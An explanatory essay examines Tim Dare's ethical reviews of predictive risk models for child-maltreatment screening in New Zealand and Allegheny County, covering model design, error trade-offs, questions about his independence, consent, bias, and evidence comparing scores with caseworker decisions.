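# Tim Dare on comparing algorithmic risk scores with unaided human judgment

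## Tim Dare and the two child-protection tools he reviewed

Tim Dare, a philosopher at the University of Auckland, argues that child-protection agencies should compare a statistical tool for predicting maltreatment with the way they already make decisions, including their errors and biases. He holds that if the tool makes fewer mistakes, refusing to use it also has moral drawbacks.

Predictive risk models are statistical formulas, fitted to past administrative records, that estimate how likely a later event is for a person or family. The resulting risk score is usually a rank, such as 1 to 10 or 1 to 20. Health services used these models before child-protection agencies did, for example to identify patients likely to return to hospital. Dare wrote ethical reviews of two models for child protection. One was a proposal in New Zealand. The other went into use in August 2016 in Allegheny County,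 Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, where it helps staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate.

### Dare's career and writings

Dare trained and worked as a lawyer before taking a doctorate in philosophy, according to his biography on The Conversation. Much of his writing concerns issues related to the professions, such as the duties lawyers owe their clients, parents' rights over their children's medical treatment, and mass vaccination. He says in the University of Auckland's *Helping government agencies treat people ethically* that his work on risk models began with a request in 2012 to assess one. Similar commissions followed in the United States, along with a continuing role at New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development. There he first assessed individual proposals to use clients' information and later helped to develop a standard procedure for such assessments,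 the Privacy, Human Rights and Ethics Framework. The ministry uses it to find a project's risks early, change the design to remove the ones it can, and weigh the rest against the expected benefits.

His main texts on risk models date from 2012 to 2018. He belonged to the team behind the New Zealand model, and Vaithianathan, Maloney and colleagues (2012), in *Vulnerable Children*, list him among its members under "Ethics". He defended the model against early critics in an NZ Herald article, *Ask how to use risk-modelling system, not why to trash it*. In his full ethical review of September 2013, *Predictive Risk Modelling and Child Maltreatment*, Dare (2013) found the model ethically justified provided that the ministry addressed his seventeen recommendations. A book chapter on the same subject appeared in 2015. Dare and Gambrill (2017) then reviewed the Allegheny tool in *Ethical Analysis*.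 Eileen Gambrill, of the University of California, Berkeley, writes on how people in the helping professions reason and where they go wrong. The two completed their review before the tool's launch, so they had no results from its use. In a shorter article, *Tread carefully with big data ethics*, Dare (2018) discusses what explanations agencies owe people. He points out that a patient who asks about an MRI scan probably wants evidence that it is accurate and useful, and doesn't need the quantum mechanics explained.

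Dare also led a project on the ethics of predictive analytics in social policy, with a grant from the Marsden Fund, which supports research in New Zealand. The Centre for Social Data Analytics' *An Ethical Framework for Social Policy Applications of Predictive Analytics* dates the project to 2018–2020 and describes practical guidelines as one of the project's planned results. Publications from the project are hard to find. PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers' work, lists none, and its only item by Dare from after 2020 is a 2023 chapter on Atticus Finch, the lawyer in *To Kill a Mockingbird*.

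### How the New Zealand model worked

Vaithianathan and colleagues built their model from existing government records. The ministry linked welfare benefit files to child-protection files and removed identifying details. The sample consisted of 57,986 children born between January 2003 and June 2006 whose families had started a period on a benefit before the child turned two. They made up about a third of all births in those years. The researchers knew whether, by the fifth birthday, each child had a substantiated finding of neglect or of emotional, physical or sexual abuse. A substantiated finding is an agency's official conclusion that maltreatment occurred. Some maltreatment never leads to one, and the researchers used the phrase "maltreatment finding" as a reminder that they were predicting an entry in an administrative record.

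They split the children at random, 70% for fitting the model and 30% for testing it. The fitting began with 224 candidate variables, among them earlier child-protection reports about the child, the caregivers' ages and qualifications, the family's time on benefits, and the caregivers' own childhood contact with child protection. A statistical procedure called stepwise probit regression discarded the variables that made no significant contribution and kept 132. The resulting formula has this shape:

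Pr(finding by age five) = Φ(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₃₂x₁₃₂)

Each x is a fact about the child, the family or the household, and each b is the weight the fitting procedure gave it. The function Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts the weighted sum into a probability. The researchers warned against reading the weights as causal effects, because the procedure selects whatever helps separate high-risk cases from low-risk ones. In use, the computer would have recalculated the probability whenever a new benefit period began, for instance because a caregiver's partner moved in or out. It would have reported the result as a score from 1 to 10, with 10 for the riskiest tenth.

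By their fifth birthdays, 48% of the children in the test group with a score of 10 had a maltreatment finding, compared with 29% of those with a score of 9 and about 2% of those with a score of 1. The usual measure of this kind of performance is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen case with the outcome above a randomly chosen case without it. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% is perfect. The New Zealand model had an AUC of about 76%, which does not mean it was right about 76% of families. The AUC measures how well the model ranks cases overall and does not show what score should lead an agency to act.

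That line is the threshold, the score at or above which the agency flags a family. Wherever it falls there will be two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a family that the agency flags but that does not have the predicted outcome; a false negative is a family that the agency does not flag but that does have it. Lowering the threshold trades false negatives for false positives, and raising it does the reverse. Vaithianathan and colleagues suggested acting on scores of 9 and 10. Those scores covered about 5% of all New Zealand children and 37% of all children with a finding by age five, in a country where 5.4% of children had one. For every 1,000 children, that works out roughly as follows:

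| | Finding by age five | No finding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (score 9 or 10) | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 34 | 916 | 950 |
| Total | 54 | 946 | 1,000 |

About nine of the 34 missed children would never have had a score, because 17% of the children with findings had no benefit period before age two. Dare, following the researchers, gives a "false positive rate" of 63%, meaning the share of flagged children who had no finding, which is what a flagged family would want to know. (The table's rounded numbers, with 30 false positives, make it 60%.) Statisticians more often use the term for the share of children without findings whom the agency flags, which is about 3% here.

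The researchers imagined offering flagged families an intensive support programme. If half of them accepted and the programme cut maltreatment by 46%, as a nurse home-visiting scheme had done in the United States, they expected it to prevent 280 cases every two years. Dare was wary of tying help to fixed tenths of the risk ranking. He also asked that families be free to decline, that only senior and trained staff see risk information, and that doctors and social workers keep referring children as before. The government did not proceed. McLean's *Call to stop child abuse risk modelling study* reports that the social development minister, Anne Tolley, opposed even an observational study of 60,000 babies.

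### How the Allegheny tool works

Until August 2016, call screeners in Allegheny County relied on unaided judgment, deciding what to do about a report without seeing a risk score. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017) describes the routine. A screener took the caller's account, looked up the people involved in the county's records, rated the risk and the child's safety, and consulted a supervisor. State law required screeners to send allegations of abuse or severe neglect, which made up 17% of reports in 2015, straight to investigation. They could screen in any other report, which sent it for investigation, or screen it out, which closed it without one. They could also order a field screen, a preliminary check on the child's safety, and had to do so before closing a report that involved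 a child of six or under. Between April 2010 and May 2016, they screened out 52% of the about 116,000 reports on which they had a choice.

The county had an unusually complete data system, and its screeners could already see a family's history with child protection, mental health, drug and alcohol, and homelessness services. But a single call might name a child, siblings, two parents and other adults in the house, and reading everything on all of them took time. The county also had no way to make screeners give the same fact the same weight. A father's recent trouble with the law might tip one decision toward investigation and go unnoticed in the next.

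The county therefore asked for proposals in 2014 and chose a team under Rhema Vaithianathan, the economist who had led the New Zealand study. The resulting plan was to score families only when someone called about a child. Dare and Gambrill thought this ethically significant because a call, unlike a birth, gives at least some grounds for looking into a family's records without its consent.

The developers could not copy the New Zealand outcome because, for most Allegheny reports, a substantiated finding was not defined in a very meaningful way, and deaths and near-deaths were too rare to model. They chose two substitute outcomes and built a model for each. One estimates the chance that a child whose report is screened out will be reported again within two years. The other estimates the chance that a child whose report is screened in will enter foster care within two years. Both outcomes are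 records of what callers and officials later do, so reading the score as a measure of danger to the child requires an inference. The developers worked from 76,964 records, each covering one child in one referral. They tested more than 800 variables and kept 112. The county launched the version without race as a variable, which had an AUC of 76% for foster care and 72% for repeat reports.

With the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, the screener still gathers information and makes the usual ratings, but then runs the tool, which scores every child on the referral from 1 to 20. Each score covers a twentieth of the risk ranking, so a foster-care score of 20 puts a child in the top 5%. The screener sees the highest score that either of the tool's two models gives to any child on the call, and then decides with a supervisor whether to screen the call in. The county's stated policy is that the score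 should never override a worker's clinical judgment. However, a foster-care score above a set level triggers a "mandatory screen-in" alert, and the call is then screened in unless a supervisor overrides the alert, with the reasons open to later review. About a quarter of past referrals would have triggered the alert. Investigators who take over a case do not see the score.

### The dispute over Dare's independence

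Dare's ties to the people who built these models have drawn criticism, and the record supports some of it. His NZ Herald byline calls him an author of the 2012 report on the New Zealand model. That report recommended a full ethical evaluation before anyone used the model, and Dare wrote the evaluation that the ministry then published. The bibliography of this 2013 review lists him as an author of the report, but his introduction attributes the study to "a cross-university team of researchers" without mentioning that he was on it.

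Three outside ethicists refereed the 2013 review favourably, and the government published their comments beside it. In *Predictive Risk Modelling and Child Maltreatment*, Archard (2013) of Queen's University Belfast found no obvious omissions. In *Referee report on Predictive Risk Modelling and Child Maltreatment*, Oakley (2013) of Monash University called the recommendations excellent. Downie, in *Predictive Risk Modelling and Child Maltreatment*, praised the review for comparing the model with its alternatives, but doubted that people filling in a benefit form understood that the ministry might use their answers to class them as likely to maltreat a child. The referees' comments are strong support for the quality of Dare's reasoning, but none of them discusses his part in the 2012 report, although Oakley's reference list includes it and names Dare as an author. Archard noted that the review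 takes the model's accuracy as given. He thought this harmless because the moral drawbacks seemed minor, but allowed that they might matter more if the model proved less accurate than its makers believed.

The sharper criticism, of the Allegheny review, came from Richard Wexler, who runs the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform (NCCPR), an American group that campaigns against needless removals of children from their families. In NCCPR's *Predictive analytics in Pittsburgh child welfare* (2018), he objected to press accounts that called the ethics review "independent", because Dare had published with Vaithianathan. He likened Dare to a baseball umpire who helps to coach one of the teams. Vine's reading list, *MSD trials Predictive Risk Modelling*, confirms the joint work, as it includes a 2014 article by Dare, Vaithianathan and a third member of the New Zealand team. Wexler conceded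 that Dare might still be objective, but thought the county could have found two reviewers with no such ties. He also called the review superficial and complained that it cited only the tool's designers and Dare himself. That complaint is slightly unfair, because the reference list also has two works by Gambrill, but it has nothing by anyone other than the designers and reviewers.

The county's own documents weaken any defense of the review that rests on Gambrill's part in it, even though Wexler's complaint about joint publications was aimed at Dare alone. In its formal reply to the review, Allegheny County Department of Human Services calls Dare and Gambrill "an independent team of ethicists". In the same publication, the developers' report lists both of them in the consortium that submitted the winning proposal, which would make them members of the group whose product they assessed. The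 county's introduction leaves them out of the team and presents their review as a separate exercise.

These ties don't affect the principle that an agency should compare a tool with what it already does, which a reader can judge regardless of who proposes it. They matter more for the factual premise that the models are more accurate. In 2013 Dare said that he was not checking the claims about the model's power. In 2017 Dare and Gambrill asserted that risk models are "more accurate than any alternative", including experienced professionals, and cited no study at that point. The county repeated the claim in its reply as a reason to go ahead. It hired Stanford University and the consultancy Hornby Zeller Associates, through a separate call for proposals, to measure the tool's effects in practice.

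## Why Dare compares a tool with current practice, and how he weighs errors

Dare starts with the decisions that child-protection agencies already make. In the 2013 review, he traces organised child protection back to the 1870s and lists the risks that every approach since then has carried. Agencies may reach a child too late, disrupt a family that would never have harmed anyone, stigmatise parents or demoralise their own staff. His point is that an agency without a predictive risk model still has a method, and that this method also does serious harm. He doesn't mean to condemn earlier caseworkers, or to promise that a model will end these failures.

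### The steps of the argument

An agency has to decide what to do about a family with or without a model, and every way of deciding produces some false positives and some false negatives. A model's errors therefore count against it only so far as they are worse than the errors the agency would otherwise make. This is why Dare calls the ethical questions "essentially and unavoidably comparative", a phrase he and Gambrill repeat in the Allegheny review. If the model makes fewer mistakes, those that remain are a reason to limit the harm they do, but not to return to a method that makes more.

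Dare and Gambrill see "significant ethical issues in not using the most accurate risk prediction measure", because a less accurate method wrongly flags more families and leaves more children unprotected. On this view, an agency that declines to use the more accurate method is partly responsible for the extra mistakes.

That wording is more cautious than some later versions, since other considerations can outweigh an ethical issue. NCCPR quotes a Pittsburgh Post-Gazette opinion article that restated it as a finding that declining the tool would be unethical. According to a report on the social work blog Reimagining Social Work, Vaithianathan also said the New Zealand ministry's decision not to use her model as intended was unethical.

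Dare became more confident over the years in the factual premise that predictive tools do better than current practice. In his NZ Herald article, he wrote that the promise of greater predictive power "must not be ignored" if it was well founded. In the 2013 review he judged other ways of identifying families "no better and quite probably worse", and the Allegheny review makes the claim without even that qualification. The moral claim depends on this premise in all three texts, even where it is no longer stated as a condition.

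Dare and Gambrill describe a common bias in which people regard errors of omission, such as failing to act, as less harmful than errors of commission, such as removing a child from her family. The same bias could make it seem safer for an agency to refuse a tool and keep its current procedures. But Dare's own work offers a defence of part of this asymmetry. His 2013 review draws on John Stuart Mill, who allowed the state to prevent harm to others but thought its preventive powers easier to abuse than its power to punish. Dare concludes that the state should use the least intrusive means that will work. Anyone who agrees has a reason, not just a bias, for holding the state to a higher standard when it intervenes than when it doesn't.

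Dare defends acting on uncertain predictions, even though many flagged families will never maltreat a child and it seems unfair to burden people for something they haven't done. He argues that social workers estimate the probability of harm all the time, with or without a model, and that refusing to act without certainty may be "an unethical abrogation of responsibility". His example is vaccination, which also burdens many people who would never have caught the disease.

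Kent, Fazel and colleagues (2026) also make this argument in *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts*, complaining that critics of algorithms often forget that the alternative is unaided human judgment. If a tool is even slightly more reliable, fair and accurate, they see a strong case that it is the lesser of two evils. They say only that an imperfect tool is "often" better than none, because police forces also adopt tools in haste and then have few staff who can tell when one has stopped working.

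### When greater accuracy reduces both kinds of error

Dare and Gambrill say that more accurate instruments will produce fewer false positives and fewer false negatives. Whether they do depends on how many families the agency flags. Suppose that it flags k families, that P families in the whole population have the predicted outcome, and that T of the flagged families are among them. Then:

false positives = k − T

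false negatives = P − T

If k stays the same, each additional correct flag removes one false positive and one false negative, and the claim holds. If k rises, false negatives still fall whenever T rises, but false positives fall only if T rises by more than k does.

Some invented numbers show the difference. Take 1,000 families, 100 of which have the outcome:

| | Flagged (k) | Correctly flagged (T) | False positives | False negatives |
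|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 100 | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| Tool, same number flagged | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Tool, lower threshold | 200 | 70 | 130 | 30 |
| Tool, higher threshold | 50 | 30 | 20 | 70 |

With 100 flags, the tool misses fewer cases and wrongly flags fewer families than current practice. With the lower threshold, it misses 30 cases, compared with 70 under current practice, but it wrongly flags 130 families instead of 70 and makes more mistakes in total, 160 against 140. Lowering the threshold doesn't change how well the tool ranks families. The agency has used the same ranking to reach more children, but it also wrongly flags more families. A higher threshold would miss as many cases as current practice and produce 50 fewer false positives.

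Choosing a threshold requires judging how bad each kind of error is. If a missed case is w times as bad as a needless flag, the total harm is (k − T) + w(P − T). In the example, the tool with the lower threshold does less harm than current practice if w is above 1.5, but less harm than the same tool with 100 flags only if w is above 4. No measure of accuracy determines w. Dare and Gambrill note that a higher threshold also has drawbacks, but they leave the trade-off out of their concluding claim.

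In New Zealand, flagging scores of 9 and 10 would flag 5,000 of every 100,000 children (k). About 1,900 of those flagged would have findings (T), and about 3,100 would be false positives. Another 3,500 or so children with findings would not be flagged. Flagging 5,000 children at random would find about 270 with findings, so the model finds about seven times as many as chance would.

The "false positive rate" of 63% that Dare reports is the share of flagged children who had no finding. A reader who mistook it for the share of all 94,600 children without a finding who were flagged would conclude that the tool wrongly flagged nearly 60,000 children.

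Dare cites earlier research for the general view that statistical tools beat professional judgment, but he doesn't say how many of these children caseworkers would have flagged or missed. He needs that figure to follow his own principle of comparing a tool with current practice, ideally with caseworkers and the tool flagging the same number of families.

### Weighing errors by their consequences

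Dare never gives w a value. He argues that an agency can change how much a false positive matters by deciding what happens to a flagged family. His main illustration is the blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), which doctors use to look for early prostate cancer. The organisers of the largest European study of the test used the World Health Organization's screening principles as their benchmark, yet many medical bodies now advise against testing all men.

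Dare gives an American estimate of what happens when doctors screen 1,000 men aged 55 to 69 for prostate cancer over a decade. Between 100 and 120 have a false positive that leads to a biopsy, and about a third of the men who have a biopsy suffer at least moderately unpleasant symptoms. Doctors diagnose cancer in 110 men, and about 50 of those have complications from treatment, ranging from incontinence to serious heart trouble and death. The screening prevents at most one death from prostate cancer.

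About 75% of men over the usual cut-off for a biopsy turn out not to have cancer, compared with the 63% of flagged New Zealand children who had no finding. Dare can compare these figures because both are shares of positives. The consequences of a false positive differ more than the rates do, since the man faces a biopsy while the family would have been offered help. Dare thinks some of those families would benefit, because parents can need support without being a danger to their children. Some would also have a finding later, as the share of children with a score of 10 who had one rose from 48% at age five to slightly more than half by age seven.

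This reasoning depends on the help being effective, and the evidence Dare reviews is mixed. The Nurse Family Partnership, the American home-visiting scheme on which the researchers based their forecast, reduced substantiated reports, but that effect was testable at only one of its three trial sites. Early Start, a New Zealand scheme, led parents to report less harsh punishment but made no difference to recorded contacts with the child-protection agency. Dare judges the evidence sufficient, partly because he counts wider benefits such as better parenting. That is a generous reading, because if a scheme improves parenting but prevents little maltreatment, correctly flagging a child achieves less than the forecast assumes.

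Most of his safeguards limit the harm a false positive can do. He wants families to be free to refuse help, because a court can compel parents only after due process has established that they broke a legal standard, and a family with a high score may have done nothing. He notes that civil courts apply the "balance of probabilities" to past wrongs, not to forecasts, even though 48% looks close to that standard. Compulsion might also drive families away from help. His example is a couple who hid their three-year-old son to keep him from cancer treatment.

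Dare distinguishes between giving staff a family's full details, a name with a score, and only a name on a list. He prefers the list if staff can offer effective help with it, and he expects the agency to show why it needs more. Experienced staff would then make their own assessment. They would need training against confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits a first impression and ignore the rest. A high score could trigger this bias, although Dare thinks it could also help staff check their assumptions about what sort of people harm children. Downie, one of his referees, observed that much of the case for the model depended on the ministry following these recommendations, and proposed checking on them five years after launch.

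The Allegheny review keeps most of these safeguards, but a high score there can lead to an investigation, which a family can't turn down as it could a home-visiting scheme. In its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services says the "intervention" resulting from the prediction is the investigation. Dare and Gambrill describe what follows a high score as further inquiry and help. But Veale (2019), reviewing a later county model in *Draft Ethical Report Concerning Predictive Modelling in the Allegheny Babies and Families*, writes that opening an investigation involves "wielding the power of the state" against a private citizen. By Dare's own method, a false positive should therefore weigh more in Allegheny than in New Zealand. He and Gambrill acknowledge the burden on families but don't ask how far it shifts the balance.

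### Scoring at birth and scoring at a call

The two reviews also differ on when an agency may score a family. In 2013 Dare approved a model that would have scored small children merely because their families had claimed a benefit, and he recommended extending it to as many children as possible. The ministry was then considering a version based on birth registrations, which would have covered 94% of live births, more than 60,000 a year.

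Four years later, Dare and Gambrill preferred to wait for a call, because at birth there is "no independent reason" to set aside the usual assumptions about consent. They also favored waiting because the county would look into fewer families' records, and because a diligent screener could already have looked up the same information by hand.

This looks like a change of mind, though Dare and Gambrill don't present it as one. In 2013, Dare doubted that people filling in benefit forms gave informed consent, or that compulsory birth registration could count as consent. He thought children's need for protection could outweigh the lack of consent, provided few people saw the scores and families could refuse help. The two positions are compatible if an early score may lead only to an offer of help, while a call helps to justify an investigation. But Dare and Gambrill never say this explicitly, and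 their remarks on consent weaken his earlier case for scoring nearly everyone.

The best argument for scoring children early is that nobody ever calls the county about some of them. According to Veale, about 65% of child fatalities in Allegheny County, mostly of babies and toddlers, involve children whom nobody had referred to the county. The county later built a model for newborns, and the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Implementing the Hello Baby Prevention Program in Allegheny County* (2020) describes the first version, in use as of September 2020. NCCPR (2019) had objected that the ethics review approved the call-screening tool partly on the understanding that it would not score every child at birth.

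That is a fair reading of what Dare and Gambrill say about consent, but Hello Baby is a separate programme that offers voluntary services. The county commissioned new reviews of it from Veale and from Deborah Daro of the research centre Chapin Hall (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, *Response to Independent Reviews of the Hello Baby Predictive Risk Model*, 2020). Veale asked the county to pledge never to use the score to start an investigation. He also wanted it to keep looking for forms of outreach that need no algorithm, and to let health workers bring in families who are poorly represented in the records. Dare had set much the same conditions in 2013.

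New Zealand moved in the opposite direction. Vine writes that by July 2015 the ministry was testing the model on children who had already been reported, and that Tolley thought it was unlikely to go further.

### Options the comparison leaves out

Dare's principle calls for comparison with "plausible alternatives", but he mostly compares one way of predicting maltreatment with another. Even then, he passes over the simple method of choosing families from a short list of known risk factors. Patrick Kelly, head of New Zealand's main child abuse unit, pointed out that services already did this, and asked why the government didn't just implement it. Dare answered in the NZ Herald that the model promised greater predictive power, but didn't say how much greater.

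Other critics wanted the government to spend the money on the conditions in which families live. The Child Poverty Action Group's *Child abuse*, a review of 25 years of research, identifies poverty as a key risk factor, and the group called the government's response far too narrow. A writer on Reimagining Social Work argued that a service for individual families stigmatises them, can't address the wider policies that put them at risk, and draws attention away from those policies. Emily Keddell, a social work researcher, raised a similar suspicion in the title of a 2015 article, asking whether predictive modelling is "child abuse prevention or neo-liberal tool".

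On universal services, Dare replies that New Zealand already offers every family up to twelve child-health checks before the age of five, yet maltreatment persists. Giving every family intensive help would be expensive, and most of it would go to families at no elevated risk, who would also face the intrusion. In the terms used above, an agency that treats every family as flagged misses nobody but has 94,600 false positives for every 100,000 children. Dare would therefore keep the universal checks and add targeted help.

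Dare suggested in the NZ Herald that savings from better prediction might go towards relieving poverty. In a 2014 article on whether poverty reduction is enough, he, Vaithianathan and Irene de Haan argued that a strategy against child poverty needs money and agreement between political parties, and that while these are lacking it is prudent to plan for poverty's consequences as well.

The reply on universal services is persuasive against anyone who would abolish targeted help, but much weaker against the case for poverty relief. Extra income for a family that would never have harmed a child is neither an intrusion nor a waste, so the argument from false positives doesn't apply. Dare doesn't compare poverty relief with risk scores. Whether it would prevent more maltreatment is an empirical question, and the *Welfare and tax settings research brief* from Oranga Tamariki, New Zealand's children's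 ministry, reviews experimental studies of how income affects maltreatment.

### Whether beating a poor practice is enough

A tool could also do better than current practice and still be unjust. If people report some groups more readily than others, and caseworkers then judge those groups more harshly, a model fitted to the resulting records may reproduce the pattern, as the writer on Reimagining Social Work warned. Black children in Allegheny County were almost three times as likely as white children to have some contact with the child welfare system. In their review, Dare and Gambrill accept that biased records could lead the tool to overstate a family's risk.

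They compare this with predictive policing, in which past stops of young black men become grounds for stopping more of them. They think the objection doesn't apply to the Allegheny tool because a high score leads to a closer look, which can correct a mistake, and to help for families who need it. They add that the disparities existed before the tool. A home visit can correct a wrong score for one family, but more families from one group still have to go through the visit.

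Dare thinks an agency may weigh such burdens against benefits. He rejects the idea that rights are trumps, which beat every other consideration, because rights conflict in child protection. A parent's right to privacy may stand in the way of a child's right to safety, so somebody has to weigh the two. Critics who think certain intrusions are wrong however well they compare with current practice will not accept his test.

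Besides comparing a tool with current practice, Dare weighs its benefits against its drawbacks. He and Gambrill say that whether the Allegheny tool is ethical depends largely on this balance, and they ask what good it does to diagnose more asthma if no effective treatment follows. A tool could improve on a bad practice and still fail this test. Dare made a similar allowance in 2018, when he warned against holding big data to stricter rules than everyday practices with which people are "justifiably comfortable". The word "justifiably" means that a practice nobody can justify does not set the standard for big data. It is odd that he and Gambrill find it "hard to conceive of an ethical argument against" the most accurate instrument, since their own pages on consent, stigma and ineffective services contain several.

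## What past records show about the accuracy of scores and caseworkers

Dare's comparison favours risk models only if they are more accurate than the people who now decide. Neither Dare (2013) nor Dare and Gambrill (2017) tested this premise. Douglas County, Colorado, later relied on it when it used the Allegheny ethics review instead of commissioning its own. *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019) repeats the claim that the tool is more accurate than current decision-making.

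The easiest way to test the claim is with past records. Researchers calculate the scores old cases would have received, then compare them with what caseworkers decided and what happened to the children.

### Dare's case for reliability over explanation

In his 2018 article, Dare discusses what evidence people should want from such a system. European rules had just given people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and New Zealand officials were asking for explanations in plain language. Dare replies that his doctor may use a digital thermometer to decide whether he can safely have a flu shot, even though neither of them understands how it works. He argues that it doesn't matter how the thermometer arrives at 36.7º, provided he knows that it does so reliably. He accepts that agencies need some insight into a model to catch improper correlations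 and find out what has gone wrong, but thinks it is unclear how much they need.

The 2017 review lists transparency among the advantages of risk models. Dare and Gambrill mean that outsiders can measure a model's error rates and allow for them, which is much harder with a screener's judgment. In the later article's terms, this is evidence of reliability, so the two papers don't conflict.

Within months of the launch, Allegheny County faced a choice between reliability and explanation. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, the developers tried a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, and got an AUC of 88% for foster care, compared with 77% for the older method. They couldn't explain why the random forest scored one person above another, so they recommended adding it as a separate flag and keeping the more familiar score. Dare's argument would favour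 the random forest if the 88% is sound. That figure may be too high, because the developers' original test split the records at random, so siblings from one call could appear in both the data used to fit the model and the data used to test it.

A thermometer is also easier to check than a risk model, because anyone can compare it with a second thermometer, and temperature is what the doctor wants to know. Researchers mostly have to check a child-protection model against the agency's own files, which contain what people reported and what officials decided.

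### Studies of statistical and professional prediction

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared clinicians' forecasts with those of simple formulas, and found that the formulas usually did at least as well. The best-known later review, by William Grove and colleagues in 2000, covered 136 studies of health and human behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly better in a third to a half of the studies, and people were clearly better in only a few.

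The research Dare cites is closer to child protection. It includes a 2000 article by Gambrill and Aron Shlonsky and reviews by Amy D'Andrade and colleagues (2008) and Jane Barlow and colleagues (2012). Much of this literature compares actuarial checklists, whose items and weights come from data, with checklists that experts have agreed on. These comparisons help an agency choose a checklist, but they are weak evidence about how accurate caseworkers are without one.

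Keddell's *Algorithmic Justice in Child Protection* (2019) cites a more recent meta-analysis by Bartelink and colleagues (2015), which put the gain from actuarial tools at around 10%. In some of its studies, tools and professionals did about equally well, and in a few the professionals did better, especially when the decision was complex. Keddell also describes a commercial tool from the American organisation Eckerd Connect that its users soon dropped. It gave 4,000 children a 90% or higher chance of death or serious injury, yet missed children who did come to serious harm.

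These findings support a weaker claim than Dare and Gambrill's. Statistical prediction is usually somewhat more accurate than professional judgment, but an agency can't assume that a particular model will be.

### New Zealand caseworkers and models on the same cases

Two New Zealand studies compare a model with caseworkers' actual decisions. Rea and Erasmus (2017), in *Report of the Enhancing Intake Decision-Making Project*, used reports about 28,033 children from the first half of 2014. They counted a decision to refer a child for further assessment as correct if the agency later intervened further or received another report of concern within two years. A decision not to refer was correct if neither happened. By this measure, the caseworkers' decisions were right in about 60% of cases and the model's in about 66%. The model made both kinds of error less often, referring more of the children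 with a later concern and fewer of those without one.

Barmomanesh (2025), in *Potential Unfairness Associated with the Development of Predictive Risk Models*, repeated the exercise with 16,233 children reported in the year to March 2018 and followed them for four years. Existing decisions were right 60% of the time and the model 67%. But the model also referred more children, 64% against 53%, so part of its advantage could come from a lower threshold. The published rates are enough to check this. For every 1,000 children reported, they work out roughly as follows:

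| | Referred | Correctly referred | Wrongly referred | Missed | Share of decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | 530 | 350 | 180 | 220 | 60% |
| Model | 640 | 440 | 200 | 130 | 67% |
| Model, with about a sixth of its referrals dropped at random | 530 | 365 | 165 | 205 | 63% |
| Refer everyone | 1,000 | 570 | 430 | 0 | 57% |

If the model's referrals are dropped at random until it refers only as many children as caseworkers did, it still makes about 30 fewer mistakes per 1,000 children. This is a minimum, since no agency would drop referrals at random and dropping the lowest-scored ones should reduce mistakes further. Dare's argument needs this comparison, which favors the model by a modest margin.

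The last row shows why the 60% figure means little. An agency that referred every child would be right 57% of the time, because more than half the children had a later concern on file. By this measure, caseworkers' decisions were only slightly better than referring every child, and the model's weren't much better.

### Allegheny and Colorado calls scored after the fact

The Allegheny developers found that screeners had often disagreed with the scores the tool would have given. The highest-risk group covered about a quarter of all referrals. Screeners had closed 25% of the calls in that group and investigated 24% of the calls in the lowest-risk group. Within two years, 22% of the children in the highest-risk group entered foster care, compared with 2% in the lowest.

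The disagreement was greater in Douglas County. Staff there investigated 46% of the children with a score of 1, and only 0.3% of those children were removed from home within two years. They closed the cases of more than 40% of the children with a score of 20, and 27% of those children were reported again and removed. Vaithianathan and colleagues call both the investigation rate for low scores and the closure rate for high scores excessive.

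The developers in Allegheny also tested the tool against simple rules that staff could apply without a computer. This partly fills the gap that Dare left when he didn't say how much a model adds to a short list of risk factors. The test is a fair one, since the rule and the tool flag the same number of calls each time:

| Rule for flagging a call | Share of calls flagged | Placed in foster care within two years: rule | Placed within two years: tool |
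|---|---|---|---|
| Report from a school, doctor, court or the police | 42% | 12% | 20% |
| At least two reports in the past year | 21% | 15% | 27% |
| At least two reports in the past year, and a report from one of those professionals | 15% | 14% | 30% |
| A child under seven and at least one report in the past year | 13% | 14% | 31% |

The tool finds about twice as many future placements as the narrower rules. Children in its top group were 23 times as likely to enter care as those in its lowest group, compared with nine times for a checklist called Structured Decision Making. This second comparison is less useful because the checklist figures came from California, where the researchers followed families for 18 months instead of two years and fewer children entered care.

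None of this proves that the screeners were wrong to close high-scored calls. They had heard the allegations, which the scores don't reflect, according to what the county told its staff. A family with a long history may be the subject of a trivial complaint. Deciding whether a call needs an investigation is also different from predicting whether the child will enter care within two years.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

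Researchers see what happened after the decision that the agency made, and never what would have happened after the other one. The foster-care model is fitted only to calls that screeners chose to investigate, so it estimates

Pr(removal within two years | family's records, call investigated)

and the county then applies the estimate to every call. This is safe only if investigated and closed calls with the same records carry the same risk. If screeners pick out the worrying calls by what they hear on the phone, the risk is lower among the closed ones.

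Suppose 100 calls have the same score. Screeners investigate 75, and 30 of those (40%) end in a removal. Nobody knows how many of the other 25 would have ended in a removal if screeners had investigated them. It could be any number from none to all 25, so the true rate for the whole group is between 30% and 55%. A larger sample of calls wouldn't narrow that range.

The developers acknowledge that a proper test would need children whom the agency had left alone after the first report, and say that no such data exist in child protection. Their second model predicts repeat reports after a closed call. It uses the calls that the first model leaves out, but it depends on somebody phoning again. If a child is harmed and nobody calls, the child's file looks the same as a safe child's.

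An investigation can distort the comparison in both directions. It may uncover a problem that would otherwise have stayed hidden, which makes the decision to investigate look right, or lead to help that prevents harm, which makes the decision look like a false positive. The New Zealand comparisons have this weakness too, and Rea and Erasmus say their measure won't always be correct.

The predicted events are also decisions that people make. A child is removed when officials ask for it and a judge agrees, and a substantiated finding depends on who investigates. In one New Zealand study that *Algorithmic Justice in Child Protection* cites, the local office handling the case was the fourth strongest predictor of a finding, even after the researchers controlled for other variables. About 10% of New Zealand children born in 1998 had a finding. In a long-running study of another group of New Zealanders,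 researchers judged that 10% had definitely been abused and a further 27% probably had.

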